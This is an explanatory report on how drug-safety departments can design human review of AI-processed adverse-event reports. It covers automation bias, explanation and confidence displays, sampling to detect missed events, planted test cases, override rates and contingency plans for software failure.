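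Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a report from the researchers' university, describes one of the biased models, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To catch the error, a clinician had to know what the colours meant and recognise that bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia. A hurried clinician might notice only that the heatmap highlighted the chest. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar lack of benefit from heatmaps among 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% with heatmaps as well, a further gain that was not significant.

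Language models produce written explanations, which are easier to follow than heatmaps. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomized 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output.

| What radiologists saw | Model's first answer correct | Followed the model's first answer when it was wrong | Change in accuracy compared with no AI |
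|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% | +5.0 points (may be chance) |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | +12.2 points |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% | 63–80% | +2.5 points (may be chance) |

(The ranges depend on whether the model's explanation was correct.)

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognise the model's errors. Their results support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with the bare diagnosis. Part of the reasoning's advantage probably came from the model being right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. The advantage disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, although this also removed the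 cases where the format could make the most difference.

A plausible explanation can make reviewers more likely to accept a wrong answer because it changes what they check. Suppose software marks a seizure as non-serious and adds, "The patient recovered fully at home without treatment." The reviewer may check whether that sounds reasonable but never ask whether a seizure is medically important in itself. Because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any answer, a convincing reason is weak evidence that the answer is right. *Who Does What?* cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate a language model's accuracy.

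A quotation from the source is different because the reviewer can check it against text that the model did not write. It must still pass three tests: the words appear in the document, they support the software's answer, and nothing elsewhere in the document contradicts them. A program can run the first test by exact text matching, but the second needs a careful reader, and the third needs someone to read the rest of the document. The wrong start date in the antifungal case would pass the first test and fail the other two.

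Showing reviewers a quotation they don't read may be worse than showing them none. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who believed that a cited passage supported the AI's wrong answer usually gave up their own correct one. A department can check whether its reviewers read the quotations by using a method from *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. In ten cases, the researchers replaced the AI's real explanations with shuffled ones without telling the physicians. If safety reviewers accepted suggestions just as readily when the quotation was irrelevant, the quotations would not be informing their decisions.

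### Displayed uncertainty

A confidence score is meant to direct reviewers to the answers most likely to be wrong. This works only if low-scoring answers are wrong more often, which they were not in Hakim and colleagues' translation test.

Even a sound confidence score may not change what people do. In the meal experiment, participants who saw how confident the AI was whenever it was uncertain followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only an explanation.

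The veterinary study suggests one reason. Its screen showed the AI's confidence as a percentage and added a red triangle when the figure reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start reported 20% of the findings with confidence between 55% and 59%, but 48% of those between 60% and 65%. For radiologists who answered first, the share rose from 25% to 40%. A few points of confidence can't justify such large increases, so the radiologists were probably responding more to the triangle than to the number. Reviewers are likely to treat any colour or symbol that appears at a threshold as a verdict.

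*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a newer randomized trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases. According to the trial's registry entry, the display combined the model's usual accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The accuracy figure might make physicians more sceptical of all the model's answers, while the colours should direct that scepticism towards particular cases. The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show how much each contributes.

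Reviewers can read a coloured label almost instantly, but they may not check fields marked green. On an adverse-event screen, it would probably be safer to mark only the doubtful fields and show the reviewer what to check, with a message such as "Two possible start dates found" rather than "72% confident".

### Evidence for and against instead of a verdict

Software could list the facts that bear on a decision and leave the reviewer to weigh them. For the woman who vomited blood, a causality screen might show that she started the painkiller two weeks before the bleed, that she also takes aspirin, and that the report doesn't record whether she took it that week. The screen would not suggest a rating such as "possible" or "probable". This should reduce anchoring because the reviewer has no suggested rating to accept. It may also suit reviewers like those at the FDA, who asked to see the components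 of a causality program instead of its conclusion.

The closest test is Everett and colleagues' *From Tool to Teammate*, in which the program listed where it agreed and disagreed with the physician and criticised both sets of answers. Physicians scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher with it than without AI. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases, ordinary GPT-4 made no clear difference. This comparison favours the structured design, but Everett and colleagues' participants were also more familiar with AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The program also gave its own diagnoses, so the trial did not test the effect of showing physicians evidence without a diagnosis.

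Showing reviewers a list of options is not a good replacement for showing them evidence. The radiologists who saw five ranked diagnoses were the most likely to follow a wrong first answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of options makes readers less likely to think of others. A causality screen should therefore include a blank line for other explanations that the reviewer sees before the software's list.

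This format takes longer to read. The ranked lists averaged 209 words and the bare diagnoses 63, a difference that adds more than half a minute per decision at an ordinary reading speed. That is acceptable for causality but not for every field. The software also selects the evidence, so if it misses the aspirin, the reviewer will see a list that looks balanced but omits the most important fact.

### Withholding the recommendation for high-risk fields

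Hiding the software's answer keeps reviewers from anchoring on it, but they also lose the benefit when the software is right, which was large in most experiments. In the meal experiment, participants did best without AI on the questions it got wrong, but they did worst without it across all questions.

Jabbour and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of when withholding improves accuracy. Let *e* be the share of predictions that come from the biased models. Without heatmaps, seeing the AI lowers average accuracy when

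e × 11.3 > (1 − e) × 2.9

which is true once *e* exceeds about 20%. By this measure, a department whose software is usually sound would lose accuracy if it hid every suggestion. But the formula treats all errors as equally bad. If the errors that wrong advice causes do more harm than the errors that good advice prevents, as when a serious case ends up in the 90-day queue, withholding makes sense at a lower value of *e*.

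The strongest candidates for hiding the software's answer are fields where an error has serious consequences and the reviewer has to read the whole narrative anyway. Two examples are whether an event was serious when the patient was not admitted to hospital, and whether something else could have caused it. The software can still produce an answer in the background, and the department can send the case to a second person whenever that answer differs from the reviewer's. This would keep the two opinions separate, but none of these trials tested it.

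### Limits on bulk acceptance and workload

Removing the "accept all" button seems likely to reduce over-reliance, but the evidence is indirect. In the veterinary study, every finding started at "no", so findings a radiologist had ruled out and findings they had never looked at were recorded the same way. Radiologists spent an average of less than six seconds per finding. A safety screen should distinguish "not yet checked" from "checked and correct".

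*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) recommends that ultrasound staff treat each automated measurement as preliminary until they have checked it against the image. Applying the same rule to a case report with 69 values would take almost six minutes at five seconds per value, or nearly 30% of the 20 minutes that pre-filling saved in CIOMS's example. Checking only eight important fields for 15 seconds each would take two minutes. A department could therefore allow bulk acceptance for fields such as the reporter's country, and require separate confirmation for the suspected medicine, its start date, the event, its onset, the outcome and the seriousness criteria. Choosing these fields is a matter of judgement, and the department should revise the list when it learns where its software makes mistakes.

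The evidence for limiting workload is also mixed. The prescribing and tumour-cell experiments found no clear effect of interruptions or time pressure on how often people over-relied, but they lasted hours at most, so they can't show what happens when someone reviews cases all week. A minimum reading time can be justified by arithmetic. If a four-page letter takes five minutes to read, 40 such letters take more than three hours. A reviewer whose daily target leaves less time than that can't check them properly.

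### Training on known failures

Lyell and colleagues' students and the physicians in Pakistan trained in AI still sometimes followed wrong advice despite general warnings and training. Sánchez notes that teaching people about their biases has had inconsistent results, and that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biases do.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a pilot exercise for 185 medical students that combined a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits with practice on a case. The students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot, and were more accurate afterwards. This doesn't show that the lecture made them better at resisting wrong advice, because the practice or the chatbot's help could explain the improvement.

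More specific training would show reviewers what their own software gets wrong. Elnaeem's example shows why an overall figure isn't enough. With an AI guidance tool, nurses who had never used ultrasound obtained adequate images for judging the size of the heart's main pumping chamber in 98.8% of patients, but adequate images of a large vein near the heart in only 57.5%. A user who knew only the first figure would trust the tool too much when examining the vein.

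For a safety department, the equivalent would be a short set of real errors, such as the date of a repeat prescription entered as the start date, a seizure at home marked non-serious, or "no rash" coded as a rash. Reviewers would study these cases before using the software and again after each major update, because a new version may fix old faults and introduce others. Elnaeem similarly recommends rechecking automated measurements when the software changes. None of the trials here isolated the effect of failure-specific training, so its benefit for adverse-event review is an inference. The training might also lead reviewers to overlook errors outside the set, so the department would need to keep adding cases.

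### Two screens for one seriousness decision

Suppose a daughter reports that her father had a seizure at home three days after starting a new antidepressant. He recovered within minutes and did not go to hospital. The software marks the case non-serious because it finds no hospital admission. A safety physician would probably call it serious because the seizure is a medically important event.

On the first screen, the case processor sees the software's answer, "non-serious", already filled in above the highlighted words "he did not go to hospital". She can confirm or change it. On the second screen, she sees the daughter's report beside an empty list of seriousness criteria. She ticks any that apply and marks the sentence that supports her choice. The screen shows the software's answer only after she has done this. If the two answers differ, the case goes to a safety physician.

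| | Software's answer pre-filled | Reviewer's answer first | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software wrong | Reviewer more likely to accept the error | Reviewer less likely to accept it | Tested: small effect in radiology, larger in the meal experiment |
| Software right, reviewer inclined to the wrong answer | Suggestion often corrects her | She may keep her own answer | Tested: radiologists rarely changed their answers, but physicians with a written critique improved |
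| Time | Shorter | Up to about a minute and a half longer | Tested in diagnosis; no measurable difference in radiology |
| Use of the record | Shows only what she accepted or changed | Shows what she thought before seeing the software's answer | Follows from the design |
| Effect on missed serious cases | Unknown | Unknown | Not tested in drug safety |

Sending differences to a physician automatically is important because, in the veterinary study, those who answered first were less likely than the others to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. An invented example shows what could happen if the department let reviewers decide whether to refer differences. In this example, 200 of 1,000 reports are serious. With pre-filled answers, reviewers catch 40% of the serious cases that the software misses and accept all of its correct answers. Working alone, they recognise 95%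 of the serious cases that the software gets right and 70% of those it gets wrong. They then change 5% of the answers that differ from the software's, as the radiologists did. If a physician settles the differences instead, the physician is right 90% of the time.

| Serious cases still missed after review | Software misses 10 | Software misses 40 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Software's answer pre-filled | 6 | 24 |
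| Reviewer first, reviewer settles differences | 12 | 21 |
| Reviewer first, physician settles differences | 5 | 16 |

When the software works well, asking for the reviewer's answer first and letting her settle differences doubles the number of missed cases, because she keeps too many of her own mistakes. If a physician settles them instead, asking first is slightly better than pre-filling when the software is good and clearly better when it deteriorates. These results depend on the invented rates. They also assume that the reviewer tries equally hard on both screens, but she may put less effort into her own answer if she knows the software's is coming.

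In Everett and colleagues' trial, answering first added 57 to 92 seconds per case. At that rate, 1,000 reports would take an extra 16 to 26 hours, and the physician would need more time to review the differences, including those on non-serious reports. A department might therefore keep pre-filled answers for routine reports on older medicines, and ask for the reviewer's answer first for new medicines and after each software update. It could also ask for the reviewer's answer first on a random share of the remaining reports, to measure how much pre-filled answers change its own reviewers' decisions.

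## How can events that the software missed be found?

To find the events its software missed, a company has to pay people to look where the software found nothing. Some missed events are in screened-out reports, which no reviewer opens. Other software errors are in cases that a reviewer does open, but they are so rare that the reviewer stops expecting them and overlooks them. Checking a random sample can uncover both kinds of error, but finding none in a small sample is only weak evidence that there are none.

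### How much a clean sample proves

The invented company that receives 10,000 reports a month shows why missed events are hard to find. At the higher of its two thresholds, the software escalates 1,255 reports to a physician and screens out 8,745. Unknown to the company, 15 of the screened-out reports, or about one in 583, needed a physician.

If a physician reads a random 300 of the screened-out reports, each missed event has a 3.4% chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample contains none of the 15 is roughly

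(1 − 300/8,745)¹⁵ ≈ 0.59

So in about six months out of ten, the physician would find nothing.

To see what a clean sample does rule out, let *p* be the share of screened-out reports that contain a missed event, and *n* the number of reports in the sample. The chance of finding none is about (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest rate still compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%:

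(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if a sample of 300 contains no missed events, the rate of missed events could still be as high as 1%, or about 87 a month. The software would then be finding only 77% of the reports that need a physician, instead of the 95% the company expects.

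To exclude a rate above 0.2%, the physician would have to read 3/0.002, or 1,500, reports. At six minutes each, that is 150 hours, more than the 126 hours needed for all the escalated cases. The rule also applies only if the physician finds no missed events. Here the true rate is 0.17%, so a sample of 1,500 would usually contain two or three missed events and would contain none only about 6% of the time. If the physician found two, the upper limit would rise to about 0.42%, or 37 reports a month. The company could spread the reading over five months, but only if neither the software nor the mix of reports changed in that time.

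A fixed percentage is a poor guide because the rule depends on the number of reports read. In *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, an interview study of AI in healthcare, one clinician suggested auditing 10% of images. If a 10% sample of the 8,745 reports contained no missed events, that would exclude rates of missed events above 0.34% of reports. For a small company with 500 screened-out reports, a 10% sample would be only 50 reports, and the rate could still be nearly 6% even if none of them contained a missed event.

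Random sampling is impractical for some tasks because positive cases are so rare. CIOMS gives the example of a database of a million reports, 10% of which have a duplicate. A randomly chosen pair has a one in 10 million chance of being duplicates. Developers therefore often build test sets with extra positive cases, but CIOMS warns that this can make sensitivity look too high, because the events hardest for the software to recognise may also be the least likely to get into the set. It refers readers to *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* (Noren, Meldau and Ellenius, 2025) for more on the problem.

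### Why people overlook rare errors

Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect. They usually study it by asking people whether a display of similar items, such as Ls, includes a target, such as a T. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

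People who rarely find anything may miss events because they stop looking sooner. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 members of the public and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

The low-prevalence effect has proved hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts. Making people wait before they answered did not eliminate the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. A minimum reading time for case reports could fail in the same way, since a reviewer can wait without reading. Studies in which two people searched the same display have given mixed results.

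Researchers have found the low-prevalence effect with mammograms, pictures of skin lesions, baggage scans and road hazards, but these tasks all involve looking at an image or a scene rather than reading prose. CIOMS warns that the effect may also apply to people who check highly accurate AI systems, but the study it cites is another visual-search experiment. Someone reading a letter follows the sentences in order, so an unexpected hospital admission might stand out more than a faint shadow on a scan. But a reviewer who expects to find nothing can easily skim the letter. The effect is plausible in case review, but its size is unknown.

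It would also weaken the sampling calculation, which assumes that the physician recognises every missed event in the sample. If she overlooked 30% of them, as people did in Wolfe's experiment, finding none in a sample of 1,500 would rule out only rates above 0.29%, or about 25 missed events a month instead of 17.

### Choosing which screened-out reports to read

The company can find more missed events by reading more of the reports most likely to contain them. In the example, 1,952 of the screened-out reports scored just below the threshold, and these contain 12 of the 15 missed events. The other 6,793 reports contain three. If the physician took 240 of her 300 reports from the first group and 60 from the second, her chance of finding none of the missed events would fall from 59% to about 20%.

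The company must then weight the results. If the physician finds two events among the 240 reports, the estimate for that group is 2 × 1,952/240, or about 16. Applying a rate of two in 300 to all 8,745 reports would give 58, which is far too high. The 60 low-scoring reports are still necessary because they can reveal errors that the software made with high confidence. However, a single event among those 60 would imply about 113 missed events in the group, so the physician should read more of them before anyone acts on that number.

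A company can also sample more heavily from reports about new medicines, handwritten reports or reports from the first weeks after a software update. This helps only if the company guesses correctly where the software is weak.

Another option is to run a second model on the screened-out reports and have the physician read those it flags. Suppose the second model wrongly flags 10% of the reports that don't need a physician. It might find 12 of the 15 missed events if its errors are unrelated to the first model's, but only three if both models were trained on the same past decisions.

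| What the physician reads | Reports | Missed events among them | Hours of reading per missed event |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random sample | 1,500 | 2.6 on average | 58 |
| All reports just below the threshold | 1,952 | 12 | 16 |
| Reports flagged by an unrelated second model | 885 | 12 | 7 |
| Reports flagged by a similar second model | 876 | 3 | 29 |

Random sampling is therefore a slow way to find individual patients, but it's the only method in the table that gives an unbiased estimate of how many the software missed. A company that uses a second model still needs a random sample of the reports that both models screened out.

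### Planted test cases

A department can also plant cases with known errors among the real ones and count how many its reviewers catch. Becker and colleagues describe a similar system in airports, called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. In the US, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

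Airports use the system mainly to train and monitor staff. Becker and colleagues think it may also help screeners find real weapons, but they tested this only on students searching for letters. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. The T was present in 10% of the real displays. Adding 50 planted targets to 250 real displays made the students better at finding the real targets, with no increase in false alarms.

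The second experiment had two possible targets, T and O, and the researchers varied how often they planted each one. The benefit was largest for a target that made up all of the planted cases, and there was none for a target they never planted. The reason may be that planted targets change where people look first. In a third experiment, which tracked 32 students' eye movements, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6% with planted targets, although the students looked at no more items than before. They looked first at items resembling the target they had seen most often in the planted cases. A further experiment suggested that the benefit comes from making targets seem more common, rather than from giving people feedback on their answers.

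If this carries over to case reports, planting only missed hospital admissions would make reviewers better at spotting admissions but no better at recognising that a seizure at home is serious. A department would need to plant many kinds of error and keep changing them. Becker and colleagues planted one case for every five real ones in their first experiment and one for every three in their second. Even at the lower rate, the physician who reads 1,255 escalated cases a month would have to spend another 25 hours reading 251 planted ones. False alarms might also rise, as they did when Wolfe and colleagues used bursts of frequent targets in an earlier experiment, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

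Planted cases let the department estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch, which it can't do from ordinary work. The estimate is rough unless the department plants many cases. If reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 91%.

A planted case could also reach the regulator as a real one. The department should mark each planted case in a way that reviewers can't see, and have the system block its submission. CIOMS suggests inserting simulated errors in a training environment, which avoids this risk, but reviewers may be more careful there because they know they are being tested.

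The department can test the software on old reports with known answers and check whether it screens out any that need a physician's review. CIOMS suggests repeating such a test whenever the system changes. The test would reveal faults in how the software handles familiar kinds of cases, but not kinds that nobody thought to include.

### Looking back after a signal

When a company confirms a new signal, it can check again for events that its software missed. Suppose it confirms that its painkiller causes stomach bleeding. It searches every report on the medicine, including those the software screened out, and finds 40 cases of bleeding, six of them in screened-out reports. The software's sensitivity for this reaction was 85%, well below its overall 95%, and reading those six reports may show why.

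CIOMS recommends testing signal-detection methods on past signals rather than long-established reactions, because the two have different reporting patterns. The same reasoning applies to checks for missed events, since a company that tested its software only on well-known reactions might never learn how it handles the first few reports of a new one.

A look-back finds missed events months or years late, though, and only for reactions that someone has already recognised. If the software screened out so many early reports that no signal emerged, nothing would prompt the search. The search can also miss events for the same reason the software did. If "threw up blood" was coded as "vomiting", staff will have to search the reporters' original words as well as the MedDRA terms.

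### What an override rate can and can't show

The override rate is the share of the software's answers that reviewers change. It is easy to measure because the audit record already contains every change. However, a low rate is hard to interpret, because the software may make few errors or reviewers may notice few of them.

| In 1,000 answers | Good software, attentive reviewers | Poor software, inattentive reviewers |
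|---|---:|---:|
| Software errors | 12 | 50 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors that remain | 2 | 40 |

A manager looking only at the override rate couldn't distinguish these two departments, although the second has 20 times as many errors in its finished cases. Planted errors can help because they provide an estimate of the catch rate. If *O* is the override rate, *c* is the catch rate and reviewers never change a correct answer, then

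errors remaining = O × (1 − c)/c

If reviewers override 1% of the software's answers and catch 50% of its errors, another 1% of answers would still be wrong. If they catch only 20% of errors, 4% would still be wrong.

Comparing reviewers can also be informative, provided that the department assigns cases at random. If one pharmacist changes 0.2% of the software's answers while her colleagues change 3%, she may be accepting answers without checking them, or they may be making unnecessary changes. To find out which, an independent reader who hasn't seen the software's answers could review a sample of her cases and theirs. A sudden fall in the rate of changes after a software update needs the same check, because reviewers may have relaxed after hearing that the new version was better.

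Override rates cover only the cases that people review. They can't reveal anything about the 15 events in the screened-out reports.

### When to reduce checking and when to restore it

CIOMS recommends that a company start with heavy checking. As confidence in the software grows, the company may have people check less often, check fewer cases or look less closely. It should decide in advance which measurements would justify a reduction, and experts should also examine samples of the output. If performance falls, the company should increase checking again. For example, if the software has missed serious cases, people could go back to reviewing every case it marks non-serious.

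CIOMS gives no numerical thresholds, so each company has to set its own. Suppose the invented company restored full review whenever its monthly sample contained a missed event. A random sample of 300 has about a 41% chance of containing at least one, even when the software is performing exactly as expected, so the company would restore full review about five times a year without any decline in performance. If it waited for two missed events in the same sample, this would happen in only about 9% of months, or roughly once a year, but it would take longer to notice a real decline in the software's performance.

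The company's response should depend on the type of event missed as well as the number. One missed death could reasonably trigger full review immediately, because the company had a fixed rule that should have caught it. After a missed rash, the company might only read more reports of rashes. It should also recheck the reports it processed since its last satisfactory check, starting with the most recent, which may still be within the EU's 15-day limit for serious cases.

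Restoring full review would take roughly two full-time pharmacists. At two minutes per report, reading all 8,745 screened-out reports would take about 290 hours a month. A company that has already cut those jobs can't carry out its plan to restore full review.

Once the software is working again, the company needs evidence before it reduces checking a second time. CIOMS suggests documenting the criteria for reintroducing a system. Even if a sample of 300 from the repaired version contained no missed events, the miss rate could still be 1%, so the return to lighter checking should be gradual too.

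### Harms with no precedent

These methods work best for errors that resemble earlier ones. In *Black Swan Events and Intelligent Automation for Routine Safety Surveillance*, Kjoersvik and Bate (2022) worry that when a harm is unlike anything in the training data, software built to learn common patterns may treat the first reports of it as noise. In one of their examples, several patients suddenly suffer the same strange reaction, and a program that detects duplicates may mark their reports as copies of one case because they are so similar to each other and so different from all earlier reports. A program that corrects data-entry errors might also change an unusual value that was true.

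Kjoersvik and Bate argue that many medically surprising harms produce ordinary data. Cisapride, a stomach medicine, disturbed the heart's rhythm. Doctors at the time found the link implausible, but other drugs were already well known to cause the same reaction. Reports used familiar terms and accumulated in the usual way, so software should be able to process similar reports correctly. Practolol, a heart medicine, is a harder case because it caused a previously unknown syndrome, which included a thickening of the membrane around the bowel, and the early reports were vague. For silicone breast implants and suspected autoimmune disorders, reports arrived late or not at all, which no intake software can correct.

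The cisapride example may be too reassuring about software that decides which cases a physician sees. A program that relied on the medicine's name, like the triage program in CIOMS's example, could give a low score to a heart problem reported with a stomach medicine, even though every term in the report was familiar.

Kjoersvik and Bate propose that software return "requires human review" when it can't make a sound prediction, and that companies use algorithms that are as independent of each other as possible. They also propose that companies set limits for change in the data or in the model's performance, and send cases to people when either exceeds its limit. Such a limit could detect a large shift, such as a sudden rise in reports with no specific diagnosis, but five strange reports among 10,000 would hardly affect a monthly average. Finding those five would require a check on each report,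 like the one that Hakim and colleagues tested with mixed success.

The paper is an opinion article and doesn't test these safeguards. Kjoersvik works for MSD and Bate for GSK, drug companies that would benefit from wider automation, and an industry group supported the work. The practolol example still shows a limit of sampling, whatever their views on automation. A physician who reads one vague report of stomach pain has little reason to suspect a new syndrome. Someone has to see several such reports together, so screened-out reports should stay in the database and count in the reporting statistics.

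### What to do when the software fails

CIOMS says that a company's business continuity plan should cover its AI, so that safety work and legal reporting can continue if the software stops or deteriorates. A faulty program that keeps producing plausible answers is more dangerous than one that stops completely, because the failure is harder to notice and cases continue to move through the system. The plan should therefore name someone with the authority to switch the software off and state what evidence would be enough to do so.

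The company also needs to know how much work a software failure would create. If it receives 10,000 reports a month, a week-long failure would affect about 2,400. A pharmacist could sort them in about 80 hours at two minutes each. But if the software also pre-fills the fields and saves 20 minutes per case, as in CIOMS's four-person test, processing those reports by hand would take about 800 extra hours, or 20 more people for a week. Few departments can spare that many trained staff, so the plan might include an agreement with a contractor and regular practice in processing cases without the software.

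Staff would also need a way to choose which reports to read first. A simple keyword search for deaths, pregnancies and the conditions on the EMA's list of designated medical events would still work if the model failed. The search would miss cases described in unexpected words, so staff would have to read the remaining reports too, starting with those closest to their deadlines.
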